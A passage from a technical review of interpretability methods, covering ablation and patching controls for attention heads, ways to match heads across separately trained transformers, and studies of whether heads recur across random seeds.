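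The three models were trained separately and performed the same tasks, but Xu didn't match heads between them. The study is evidence about what attention patterns can prove, and only indirect evidence about whether heads recur across models.

### How far random controls vary

The conclusion can depend on which random heads an experimenter ablates as a control. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, repeated this control on Pythia 1B, which scored 4.05% on an artificial induction task with no heads ablated. Ablating one random set of heads raised its score to 36.05%. Eight other random sets gave scores from 0.65% to 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. A single set could therefore have suggested that random ablation greatly helps the model or that it nearly destroys the ability. In OLMo 1B, the scores barely varied.

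The study of attention patterns had the same problem. In Pythia's sequence task, removing the selected heads lowered the score by 38 points, 11 times the 3.4-point drop from removing one random set. Across ten random sets, the drop averaged 21 points, reducing the ratio to 1.8, and one set caused a drop of 73 points. Some of these sets came from the first layers, where Xu found that removing almost any group of heads could be destructive. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which ablates neurons, a few random sets also included essential units, and the spread of their effects kept growing as more sets were drawn.

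More draws help, but only up to a point. If $n$ of $N$ random draws have an effect at least as large as the selected head, *Refit the Probe* (2026) computes the p-value as

$$p = \frac{n+1}{N+1}$$

With ten draws, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. In a model with four heads per layer, a candidate head has only three possible controls in its own layer, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/4, however large the head's effect.

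Training more models gets around this limit. If the separator-attending head had the largest effect in its layer in three separately trained models, the probability of this happening by chance would be $(1/4)^3$, or about 1.6%. This calculation requires the experimenter to fix the rule for selecting the head in advance. A stricter control would compare that head with others that attend to SEP equally strongly, as *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) does for attention to images, though a small model may not have any such heads.

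### Tests on the running example

Suppose models A and B learn to predict every token of inputs that vary in length, so they can't find the boundary from position alone. Before SEP, they should spread their probability over all letters and SEP, and from SEP onwards they should put nearly all of it on one letter. An experimenter can then see at every position whether a model is answering.

To tell structure tracking from idle attention, the experimenter has to edit the input and also intervene on the candidate head. Moving SEP isn't enough, because an idle head's attention would follow it to the new position just as a tracking head's would. A change in the model's behaviour isn't enough either, because another component might mark the boundary.

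| Test | If the head marks the boundary | If the head is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Move SEP: "BOS a b SEP c" | The answer starts at position 3, unless the experimenter removes the head's output there | The answer may start at position 3, with or without the head's output |
| Delete SEP: "BOS a b c" | No answer starts until the experimenter inserts the head's usual output | Setting the head's output to zero repairs any damage the head causes |
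| Duplicate SEP: "BOS a b c SEP SEP" | A flag barely changes, while a segment count rises | The output stays close to zero |
| Replace SEP with an unfamiliar token | The flag weakens or disappears, and inserting the usual output restores the answer | Setting the head's output to zero works as well as inserting its usual output |
| Ablate the head | The model makes structural errors | Little changes |
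| Patch in the head's output from a sequence with an earlier boundary | The answer starts early | Nothing changes |

The effect of deleting SEP is hard to interpret on its own. At position 6, the deletion raises the other tokens' share of the head's attention from about 4% to 100%, so even an idle head may start writing information about letters. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with BOS, where removing the token can badly degrade a model even though many of the heads that attend to it are expendable. A cleaner test leaves SEP in place and sets only its value vector in the candidate head to zero, which removes the flag without changing where the head attends.

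Replacing SEP with an unfamiliar token keeps every letter at its original position. The new token might cause errors just because it is unfamiliar, so the experimenter should also put it in place of a letter and compare the errors. Duplicating SEP can't distinguish a flag from an idle head, because a second separator raises the separators' share of attention only from about 97% to 99%. Duplication can identify the segment counter described earlier, because the counter's output rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

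One technical problem with ablation is choosing what replaces the head's output. If the experimenter averages the output separately at each position, using only three-letter inputs, the average still contains the whole flag, because SEP is always at position 4. The average has to include inputs of different lengths.

An ablation can also mislead if it is applied at the wrong point in the computation. The output projection $W_O$ mixes the outputs of all heads in a layer, so the experimenter has to remove the head before that step. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared ablation before and after the projection for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found that the two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$).

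Patching can test for structure and content at once. The test copies the head's output at position 3 of the donor sequence "BOS x y SEP" into the run on "BOS a b c SEP", where position 3 holds the letter c. If the head carries only a boundary flag, model A should start answering one position early, with a. If model A answers x, the head has also carried content from the donor. For model B, timing is the clearer measure, because the letter it chooses depends on how it searches the input. If neither model's output changes, the head may be idle, or another component may outweigh it.

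### Scoring structure and content separately

Overall accuracy would not distinguish structural errors from content errors. Given the letters a, b and c, model A makes a structural error if it answers before SEP, fails to start after SEP, or loses its place and writes "a c". It makes a content error if it starts on time and keeps its place but writes the wrong letters. For example, if model A writes "c b a", it has made a content error because it used the correct format but followed model B's rule.

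A single wrong letter may not show whether the model lost its place in the input or made a content error. To tell these apart, the experimenter can supply the correct answer so far at each step, use inputs without repeated letters, and check which input position each wrong letter came from. If the model is always one position too far ahead, it has lost its place. Wrong letters with no consistent offset point to a content error.

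If B still starts on time after the ablation but copies the letters instead of reversing them, the head carries part of B's behavioural rule. The experimenter should also record the gap in score between the right and wrong letters. Xu found that ablating the heads that attended to the giver in OLMoE's recipient task left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the average score gap between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95.

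### Backup heads and heads with several jobs

Ablating an important head can have little effect if other heads do the same work. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu examined a 51-million-parameter model that had to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Removing any one of four heads lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points. These losses add up to 37 points, but removing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 69 points, from 84% to 15%.

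A backup head takes over when another head stops working. Wang and colleagues identified such heads in GPT-2's circuit for naming the recipient. In model A, if the separator-attending head is in layer 1, a head in layer 2 could take over when that head is ablated. The other heads in layer 1 run in parallel with it, so they couldn't respond to the ablation, but they might already supply the same flag. Either arrangement could make the ablation look harmless. The model has eight heads, so the experimenter can ablate the candidate together with each of the other seven, and in larger groups if needed.

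Ablating a head with several functions, like Haiku's line-width head, can instead make the boundary seem more important than it is. In Pythia 410M, Xu found a head that attended mainly to the first token but also performed induction. Removing only that head halved the model's induction score.

Researchers have studied a more varied head, L1H4, in a four-layer transformer without MLPs. They classified about 5 million rows of its attention patterns and found previous-token attention, induction and idle attention to special tokens, among other behaviours. Many rows remained unclassified. In code, the head also attended from one indented line to an earlier, more deeply indented one.

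To measure each behaviour, the researchers forced L1H4 to attend only to BOS at a single position. The share of correct predictions fell from 93% to 25% on prompts that required induction, from 100% to 4% on indentation prompts, and from 100% to 80% on previous-token prompts. In each set, the same intervention at other positions had little effect. An experimenter who had tested only the indentation prompts might have called L1H4 an indentation head and missed its other behaviours.

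If B's separator-attending head also helped B find letters, ablating the whole head would cause content errors, and the boundary flag would wrongly appear to carry the reversal rule. The experimenter can instead remove only the part of the head's output along the flag's direction, and only from SEP onwards. Structural errors after this narrower ablation would show the flag's effect, while content errors that occur only when the whole head is ablated would suggest that the head also helps find letters.

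## How are attention patterns compared when head numbers differ?

Ablation and patching can show what a head does in its own model, but an experimenter first has to decide which head of model B to compare with a given head of model A. If each model has two layers of four heads, there are 64 possible pairs. Comparing attention patterns takes little compute and can narrow these down.

### A matching procedure

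1. Write probe sequences in the format both models know. Within each probe, the separator must be at the same position for both models. Across probes, vary the number of input letters so that the separator moves.
2. Run both models on every probe and save the attention pattern of every head.
3. Flatten each pattern by writing its rows one after another. A pattern over 8 tokens becomes a list of 64 numbers, of which the causal mask sets 28 to zero.
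4. For every pair of heads, compute the cosine between the two lists, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Average each pair's cosine over all probes.
6. Match the heads using the table of averages.

Write $P_a(p)$ for the pattern of head $a$ in model A on probe $p$, and $Q_b(p)$ for the pattern of head $b$ in model B. With $N$ probes, the average similarity and the best-match similarity are

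$$\bar{s}(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_{i,j} P_a(p)_{ij}\, Q_b(p)_{ij}}{\lVert P_a(p)\rVert\,\lVert Q_b(p)\rVert}, \qquad S(a) = \max_b\, \bar{s}(a,b)$$

Bali and colleagues use this score to compare models that differ only in their seed. The score averages over probes before taking the maximum, so each head has one counterpart for all probes. If the maximum came first, a head could match a different partner on every probe and still get a high score. *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) also averages first when comparing heads in different layers of one model.

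Given "a b c", model A writes "a b c" after the separator and model B writes "c b a", which complicates the comparison. The experimenter can give each model its own correct answer, so that neither is given an answer that would never appear in its training data. Palindromes avoid the problem, since both models should answer "a b a" with "a b a". If each letter in the training data is drawn at random from an alphabet of 26, one three-letter input in 26 is a palindrome, so both models will have been trained on some.

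### Different vocabularies, lengths and layers

The cosine makes sense only if row $i$ and column $j$ mean the same thing in both patterns. The tokens can differ, because the formula doesn't use them. For example, position 4 can hold SEP in model A's input and a newline in model B's, if those are the models' separators.

Alignment by position fails when one model splits a word into two tokens and the other doesn't. The experimenter can then group positions by role: beginning marker, input, separator and answer. Adding up the columns and averaging the rows within each role turns any pattern into a four-by-four table. The experimenter can also use these tables to compare sequences of different lengths.

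Grouping discards the order within a role. As the models write their answers, A's letter-fetching head might attend to positions 1, 2 and 3 in turn, while B's attends to 3, 2 and 1. After grouping, the two heads look identical because both attend from the answer to the input. The grouped table is therefore suitable for comparing separator-attending heads but not letter-fetching ones.

The search for a match can cover either the same layer of the other model or all of its layers. Bali and colleagues tried both and got slightly higher scores from the wider search, which they expected because it has more candidates. For models of different depth, "the same layer" has no clear meaning, so the experimenter has to search all layers and record where each match was. A match in a distant layer may not be very informative, because one model can evidently contain near copies of a pattern in several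 layers. In a 24-layer BERT, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the most similar heads in successive layers had a similarity of about 0.8, on a measure that also runs from 0 to 1.

### Best match and one-to-one assignment

Suppose that models A and B have three heads each, with these average similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | .95 | .90 | .20 |
| A2 | .93 | .60 | .30 |
| A3 | .25 | .35 | .40 |

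Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. The mean is (.95 + .93 + .40)/3 = .76. Starting from model B instead gives .95, .90 and .40, with a mean of .75, so the score depends on which model comes first.

A one-to-one assignment uses each head once and maximises the total similarity:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{a} \bar{s}(a, \pi(a))$$

Here $\pi$ is a pairing of A's heads with B's. The best of the six possible pairings is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a mean of (.90 + .93 + .40)/3 = .743. Taking the highest number first would instead pair A1 with B1, leave A2 with B2 at .60, and give a mean of .65. Two models with twelve heads each have about 479 million possible pairings, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one without trying them all.

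*Convergent Learning* (2015) compared these two approaches on individual units of image-recognition networks. Both approaches gave the same partner for most units, especially those with highly correlated partners. The paper suggests that the exceptions may arise because two networks divide the same job among different numbers of units, such as six face filters in one and five in the other. Similarly, A1 and A2 might share a job that B1 does alone.

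Best match is suited to checking whether a particular head has a counterpart, and it works when the models have different numbers of heads. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) recommends this kind of matching for systems of unequal size, and chooses each partner on one set of data before scoring the pair on another. Splitting probe sequences the same way prevents a pair from scoring high only because of the probes used to select it.

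One-to-one assignment is better for measuring how much of two models' full sets of heads corresponds, because it can't count B1 twice. Merging two models also requires it, since every head needs its own place. But an assignment pairs heads even when they have little in common, as with A3 and B3 at .40, so the experimenter needs a minimum score for a match. Even the best assignment can separate heads that are each other's closest match, as it does with A1 and B1. For a single separator-attending head, checking that the best match holds in both directions is more informative than the assignment.

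### Why a raw score needs a baseline

Take one head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens and another that attends only to the first token. The two have nothing in common beyond the causal mask. In row $i$, counting from 1, the even head gives the first token a weight of $1/i$ and the other head gives it 1. Their dot product over $n$ rows is therefore

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n} = H_n,$$

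where $H_n$ is the $n$-th harmonic number. The even head's squared length is also $H_n$, because row $i$ has $i$ entries of $1/i$, and their squares add up to $1/i$. The other head's squared length is $n$. The cosine is

$$\frac{H_n}{\sqrt{H_n}\,\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{H_n}{n}}$$

This comes to .68 for 5 tokens, .54 for 10 and .30 for 50. The value is the same for any head that attends to a single token in each row, whichever token it is, so a perfect separator-attending head also scores .68 against an even head at length 5. Bali and colleagues found that similarity between seeds fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and the falling baseline could explain some of that drop.

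Rows before the separator also distort the score. Suppose two heads process "BOS a b c SEP a b c" and both attend only to SEP from SEP onwards. Before SEP, one spreads its attention evenly and the other attends only to BOS. Their cosine is .87, although they behave identically from SEP onwards. If both heads instead spread their attention evenly before SEP, but then one attends only to SEP and the other only to BOS, their cosine is still .34. Using only the rows from SEP onwards changes these scores to 1 and 0.

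High similarity scores are easy to get when many heads have similar patterns. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) reports that nearly all heads in the last layers of its model had column-shaped attention maps, which arise when many positions attend to the same few tokens. A head that attends to separator tokens produces this kind of column.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a lemma that seems to offer a low baseline for free. Take two heads whose query and key matrices have independent random entries with mean zero, and let $\tilde{A}_1$ and $\tilde{A}_2$ be their scores before the softmax on the same input. Then for every pair of positions,

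$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{A}_1 - \tilde{A}_2)_{ij}^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{A}_1)_{ij}^2\big]$$

The proof expands the square. The cross term $\mathbb{E}[(\tilde{A}_1)_{ij}(\tilde{A}_2)_{ij}]$ is zero because the heads are independent and their weights average zero, so only the two squared terms remain. The scores of two random heads therefore differ, on average, as much as unrelated numbers of the same size.

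The lemma doesn't show that their attention patterns differ, because the softmax is applied afterwards. If one head scores two tokens 0.1 and −0.1 and another scores them −0.1 and 0.1, their scores are exact opposites, but their attention weights are about .55 and .45 in one head and .45 and .55 in the other, with a cosine of .98. If a model's starting weights are small, its untrained heads all have nearly even patterns and closely resemble each other. The baseline therefore has to be measured.

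### Controls

The table shows how three controls work for an ideal head, which attends to BOS until the separator (SEP) appears and to SEP from then on. The probes are equal numbers of inputs with three, four and five letters, which puts SEP at position 4, 5 or 6. Each input is cut off after 8 tokens. If models A and B both have this head, it scores 1.00 on the real comparison.

| Control | What to compare with A's head | Score of the ideal head |
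|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Heads with random starting weights, assumed to attend evenly | .58 |
| Position-only pattern | B's pattern averaged over all probes | .83 |
| Shuffled separator | B's pattern on a probe with SEP at 6, when A's has it at 4 | .50 |

The position-only control scores as high as .83 because the ideal head always attends to BOS in the first four rows. A real score of .83 could therefore come from a head in B that ignores the separator and has learned only its usual position. In the last two rows, where the separator has already appeared in every probe, the position-only score falls to .58, so a real match is easier to detect.

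These controls also reveal an attention sink, a head that always attends to BOS. It scores 1.00 with a position-only pattern and with shuffled separators, so its perfect match between the models is not evidence of boundary tracking.

Another control is a model trained on data without structure. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained one six-layer BERT on random data and another on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia model had more similar attention patterns across its layers on both kinds of test text. They concluded that the similarity came from training on language, not from the architecture. For models A and B, a comparable control would be a model trained on sequences with SEP placed at random, so that it marks nothing.

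The maximum needs a correction of its own. If each candidate has a 5% chance of passing some threshold by luck, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of four passes is 19%. For eight candidates it is 34%, and for all 64 pairs it is 96%. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove an upper bound on this inflation when researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best. If unrelated pairs have mean similarity $\mu$ and their upward fluctuations have scale $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

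$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. The bound doesn't require the pairs to be independent.

Their remedy is to repeat the whole selection on shuffled data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same method and shuffles all layers of a model together, which keeps the relations within that model intact. For attention heads, the steps would be:

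1. Randomly reassign B's probes to A's probes, using the same reassignment for all of B's heads.
2. Recompute the average similarity of every pair of heads.
3. Take the maximum again, over the same candidates as before.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled maximum reaches the real one.

Gröger and colleagues also convert the result into a calibrated score, which is 0 up to a threshold set from the shuffled runs and 1 for a perfect match. With a threshold of .90 and linear scaling in between, a raw similarity of .95 becomes .50. When they applied this calibration to earlier claims that vision and language models converge, most of the convergence disappeared for measures that compare all data points at once, but agreement about which points are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

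This shuffle works for separator heads only if the boundary's position varies across probes. If SEP were always at position 4, reassigning the probes would leave a separator head's pattern unchanged, and a real match would look like chance.

### Other ways to compare attention

A direct separator-attention score avoids matching altogether. With the separator at position $s$ in a sequence whose last position is $n$, it is the average weight that later positions and the separator itself give to it:

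$$D(a) = \frac{1}{n-s+1}\sum_{i=s}^{n} P_a(p)_{i,s}$$

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) used comparable scores for previous-token and induction heads in small models with GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures. In one model, every head's score was negligible at training step 120. By step 200, when the loss had dropped, heads in the first layer scored highly for previous-token attention and heads in the second layer scored highly for induction. Averaged attention maps confirmed that these heads attended to the expected positions.

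A direct score works for any vocabulary and length, and finds separator-attending heads even if the rest of their patterns differ. But it detects only the behavior its formula defines. Two heads could both score .90 on sequences with one separator but behave differently when there are two, because one attends to the latest and the other to both. It therefore makes sense to use both methods, first finding the candidate head in each model by its direct score and then comparing the candidates' full patterns.

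Other measures compare patterns row by row. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two rows $p$ and $q$ with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that attend to entirely different tokens. The flattened cosine gives more weight to rows with concentrated attention, because a row that spreads its attention evenly over eight tokens has only an eighth of the squared length of a row that attends to one. Averaging the divergence over rows weights each row equally, and the per-row values show where in the sequence two heads begin to differ.

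Bhojanapalli and colleagues use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. They subtract its average from 1 to get a similarity. For the even head and the first-token head, this similarity is $H_n/n$, the square of the cosine. At length 10, the pair scores .29 by total variation and .54 by cosine, so scores from studies that use different measures aren't comparable.

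### Equal patterns with different outputs

None of these measures involves the OV circuit, so heads with different outputs can still match perfectly. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' Reuse Transformer, for example, some heads copy their attention weights from an earlier layer but keep their own value projections. A matching procedure would give such a head a perfect score with its source.

A 24-layer BERT that reused all attention patterns in 12 layers predicted hidden words with 73.64% accuracy, compared with 73.76% for the standard model. A version with no attention in 12 layers still reached 73.4%, so the 73.64% result is weak evidence that the copied patterns contributed much to accuracy. It does show that a model can function well when many of its heads have identical patterns.

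An experimenter can compare heads by recording the output vector of each one at every position. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* measured the similarity between a head's outputs at different positions in a text. One head gave similar outputs for repeated tokens across the whole input, while the others did so mainly over short distances.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) can extend this comparison to two models. Let $X$ hold the outputs of A's head, with one row per position, and $Y$ those of B's head. After subtracting each column's mean,

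$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either model's vectors leaves the result unchanged, so the models don't need a shared coordinate system. If both heads write only a boundary flag, CKA is 1 even when the flags point in unrelated directions.

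CKA also ignores the size of the outputs, so an attention sink whose tiny output switches on at SEP would score 1 as well. Its baseline is above zero, and Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated vectors of width $d$ at $n$ positions, this baseline is roughly proportional to $d/n$. For heads of width 64, the baseline is about 0.1 with 640 positions and 0.01 with 6,400. Short toy sequences supply few positions each, so the experimenter needs many sequences.

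### Aligning heads to merge models

Researchers who merge models face the same matching problem. To average the weights of two networks, they must first reorder one network so that corresponding parts line up. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (Verma and Elbayad, 2024) develops a way to do this for five BERT models trained with different starting weights and data orders.

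The method records each head's activations just before the output projection and computes the correlation between every dimension in one model and every dimension in the other. These correlations form one block for each pair of heads. Within each block, the method pairs dimensions one-to-one to maximize their total correlation, which becomes the score for that pair of heads. It then matches the heads themselves by solving an assignment over these scores. Finally, it applies the match to the weights by reordering each head's query, key, value and output weights together.

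Verma and Elbayad measured success by the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss of a weighted average of two models exceeds the mean loss of the originals. Aligning only the MLPs and averaging attention weights directly gave a barrier of 4.31. Reordering dimensions within each head, while keeping the original head numbers, lowered it to 4.13. Also matching heads between the models lowered it to 3.71. These gains are modest given standard errors of 0.20 to 0.25, but they favour matching heads over pairing them by number.

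Even after alignment, the matched heads were far from equivalent, with an average correlation between paired features of at most 0.3. One reason could be that the method only reorders dimensions, while the theorem that Tran and colleagues restate allows any invertible change of a head's internal coordinates.

Comparing the products $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$ instead of the separate matrices removes this ambiguity in standard attention. With rotary position encoding, a rotation matrix that depends on the distance between tokens sits between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so the QK comparison has to cover each distance. Both products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which can differ between models.

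### A warning from sparse autoencoders

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows that a single similarity number can be misleading when coordinates differ. It studies sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder stores the direction each feature adds.

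McCann trained two-layer transformers with 104,000 parameters on bracket sequences, using different seeds. At later points in the residual stream, at least 98% of the dictionary features in each pair of models had a counterpart whose decoder direction had a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.89. By this measure, the models had learned almost the same features.

McCann then applied one model's autoencoder to another's activations. At every internal point, the explained variance was negative, meaning that the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two models' activations on one batch of data, which raised the explained variance to between 0.976 and 0.990. In nine separately trained Pythia models with 70 million parameters, the explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 before the rotation and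 from 0.85 to 0.99 after it.

In the bracket models, the autoencoder reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, so good reconstruction after the rotation is weak evidence that individual features correspond. A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. For Pythia, the average correlation of feature activity rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it.

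McCann also argues that the rotation between two seeds is indistinguishable from a random one, which is hard to reconcile with the matching decoders. If a random rotation related the two models' coordinates, the best match among 4,000 random directions in Pythia's 512-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.2, but McCann found averages above 0.9. The paper's main text does not explain how both results can hold.

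Attention patterns avoid this failure because rotating the residual stream doesn't change them. But as with the decoder directions, a high cosine describes only half of the component. To test the other half, an experimenter could fit a rotation between models A and B, replace the output of B's matching head with the rotated output of A's separator head, and check whether B still starts its answer on time. The rotation should be fitted on sequences that the test doesn't use, because otherwise the fit itself could produce the match.

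## Do the same heads recur when only the random seed changes?

Before comparing model A with model B, an experimenter can train model A many times and change only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The same heads are most likely to recur in this setting because the task, data and architecture stay the same. Even if they recurred in every run, that would be only indirect evidence for the claim about A and B, because all of these models learn the same behaviour.

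### Retraining small language models

Bali and colleagues trained language models built like GPT-2 from different random seeds. Their 24 smaller architectures cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two versions of the training algorithm. They trained each of these with 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens of web text. They also trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 5 seeds for each version of the algorithm. In total, they trained 1,210 models across 26 architectures.

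For each architecture, one model served as the anchor and was compared with the others on 100 prompts. An anchor head's stability is its average similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer of each other model. A head with a stability of 1 has an exact copy of its attention pattern in every other model.

In the model with 8 layers of 8 heads and MLPs, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. When Bali and colleagues searched all layers for matches, most heads still matched heads at a similar depth, but middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through the network.

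Scores are high in the early and late layers partly because the heads there are alike. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its own layer and found that middle-layer heads were the most distinctive. Close matches are easy to find when heads are similar, so a stability of 1.0 may show only that the models learned the same kind of pattern, not that each head has its own counterpart. To count as its counterpart, a separator-attending head's match in another model should be clearly closer to it than the most similar head in its own model.

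### What the two-layer models add

Eight of the 26 architectures have two layers, which gives 400 models close in depth to models A and B. Unlike A and B, these models were trained on ordinary text and have 8 or 16 heads per layer.

Bali and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that correlate with instability, and found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. For the two-layer models, the appendix lists seven correlations of exactly −1 and one of exactly +1. A correlation between two points can only be −1 or +1, so each value indicates only whether the layer with larger query weights was the less stable one. If the direction were random, at least seven of the eight would be negative 3.5% of the time (9 in 256). The deeper models are better evidence, since all 18 correlations were negative, from −0.03 to −0.96.

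Large query weights could lower stability by exaggerating small differences. In the earlier example, one head scores two tokens 0.1 and −0.1, the other scores them −0.1 and 0.1, and their attention patterns have a cosine of .98. If both heads' query matrices were 20 times larger, the scores would be 2 and −2 for one head and −2 and 2 for the other. Each head would then put 98% of its attention on a different token, and the cosine would fall to .04.

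Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every training step, should therefore help. Bali and colleagues tested this by replacing the training algorithm Adam with AdamW, a version that includes weight decay. Stability rose clearly in all attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, while prediction quality hardly changed. The gain was small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Since models A and B are of this kind, weight decay alone probably wouldn't make their heads much more consistent.

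The study measures all heads without singling out those that attend to separators. But Bali and colleagues have released the trained models, so anyone could compute the direct separator-attention score for every head, using newlines as separators. If fifty seeds all had a head that attends to separators, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of training runs lack one. With five seeds, the same result would rule out only rates above 45%.

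### Why stability falls with longer prompts

To test the effect of length, Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 words. Stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens.

Their paper does not consider another possible cause, the causal-mask baseline, which falls from .68 at 5 tokens to .30 at 50. If half the heads in a layer had a perfect counterpart at every length and the other half matched only as well as this baseline, the layer's average stability would be .84 at 5 tokens and .65 at 50, even though the same heads had counterparts at both lengths.

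In a layer where every head has a perfect counterpart, stability would stay at 1. The mask could therefore produce the pattern Bali and colleagues observed, a decline that is largest in the middle layers. It is unclear how much of the decline the mask explains. Repeating the matching at each length with the prompts shuffled between models would help answer this.

### Unstable heads can still matter

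Bali and colleagues also removed each head of the anchor model and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more. The correlations were small and noisy, and in a layer with eight heads, each is computed from only eight points. Still, they don't support the idea that a head must recur because the model depends on it.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Different sets of heads may therefore produce similar information, as the weak form of universality predicts. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because stability was measured with CKA for the residual stream and cosine similarity for attention patterns. The residual stream also contains the token embeddings, which by themselves create some similarity because both models receive the same tokens.

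### Same time, different layer

Stability scores describe finished models. Trott instead followed previous-token heads through training, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott measured the average attention from a token to the one before it:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the previous token. A model's highest score typically began to rise around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks.

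The heads' location was less predictable. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same split for heads that seemed more specialized. These heads attend from an ambiguous word to the word that clarifies its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in one sentence and "friendly" in another. Across the nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

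The two studies may have largely measured the same heads, because the clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous one. Rivière and Trott checked this in the main release of the model by inserting extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The strongest head, in layer 3, then attended mostly to "of", as a previous-token head would. Another layer 3 head still attended to "friendly". The split between layers 3 and 4 is therefore probably one finding rather than two independent ones.

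Rivière and Trott also found that disabling these two heads in the main release made the model worse at separating word meanings than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. They did not repeat this test in the other seeds, so it is unclear whether the layer 4 heads do the same job.

### How starting weights choose between circuits

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) show how the same role can end up in different layers. They trained a three-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. The task required induction, which needs a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer.

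In a three-layer model, the pair can occupy layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3, and all three placements solve the task. Musat and colleagues varied the starting strengths of the links from layer 1 to layer 2 and from layer 2 to layer 3, then recorded which pair formed.

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when the link between those layers started out strong, as one would expect. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong link between layers 1 and 2, which it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both links to be strong, although it uses only one of them.

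Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits help and hinder one another. Both circuits that start in layer 1 need a previous-token head there, so they can develop together. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 for a different job and competes with both. A strong link between layers 2 and 3 may therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by holding back the one in layers 1 and 3. The boundary between competing circuits was sharp, so a small change in the starting weights could change which circuit won.

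The same-layer search can therefore miss counterparts. If one model has its previous-token head in layer 1 and another has it in layer 2, a search of layer 2 would compare the second model's previous-token head only with the first model's layer 2 heads, which may be induction heads.

Models A and B have only two layers, so their heads can be arranged in fewer ways. An induction circuit in these models must have its previous-token head in layer 1 and its induction head in layer 2. Likewise, a separator-attending head has to be in layer 1 if the letter-fetching head in layer 2 uses its output.

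### When the roles themselves differ

Heads can also divide a task in different ways. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer attention-only transformers to sort lists of numbers, using sequences such as "8 3 5 SEP 3 5 8". Most of their models had two heads and sorted lists of ten distinct numbers between 0 and 50.

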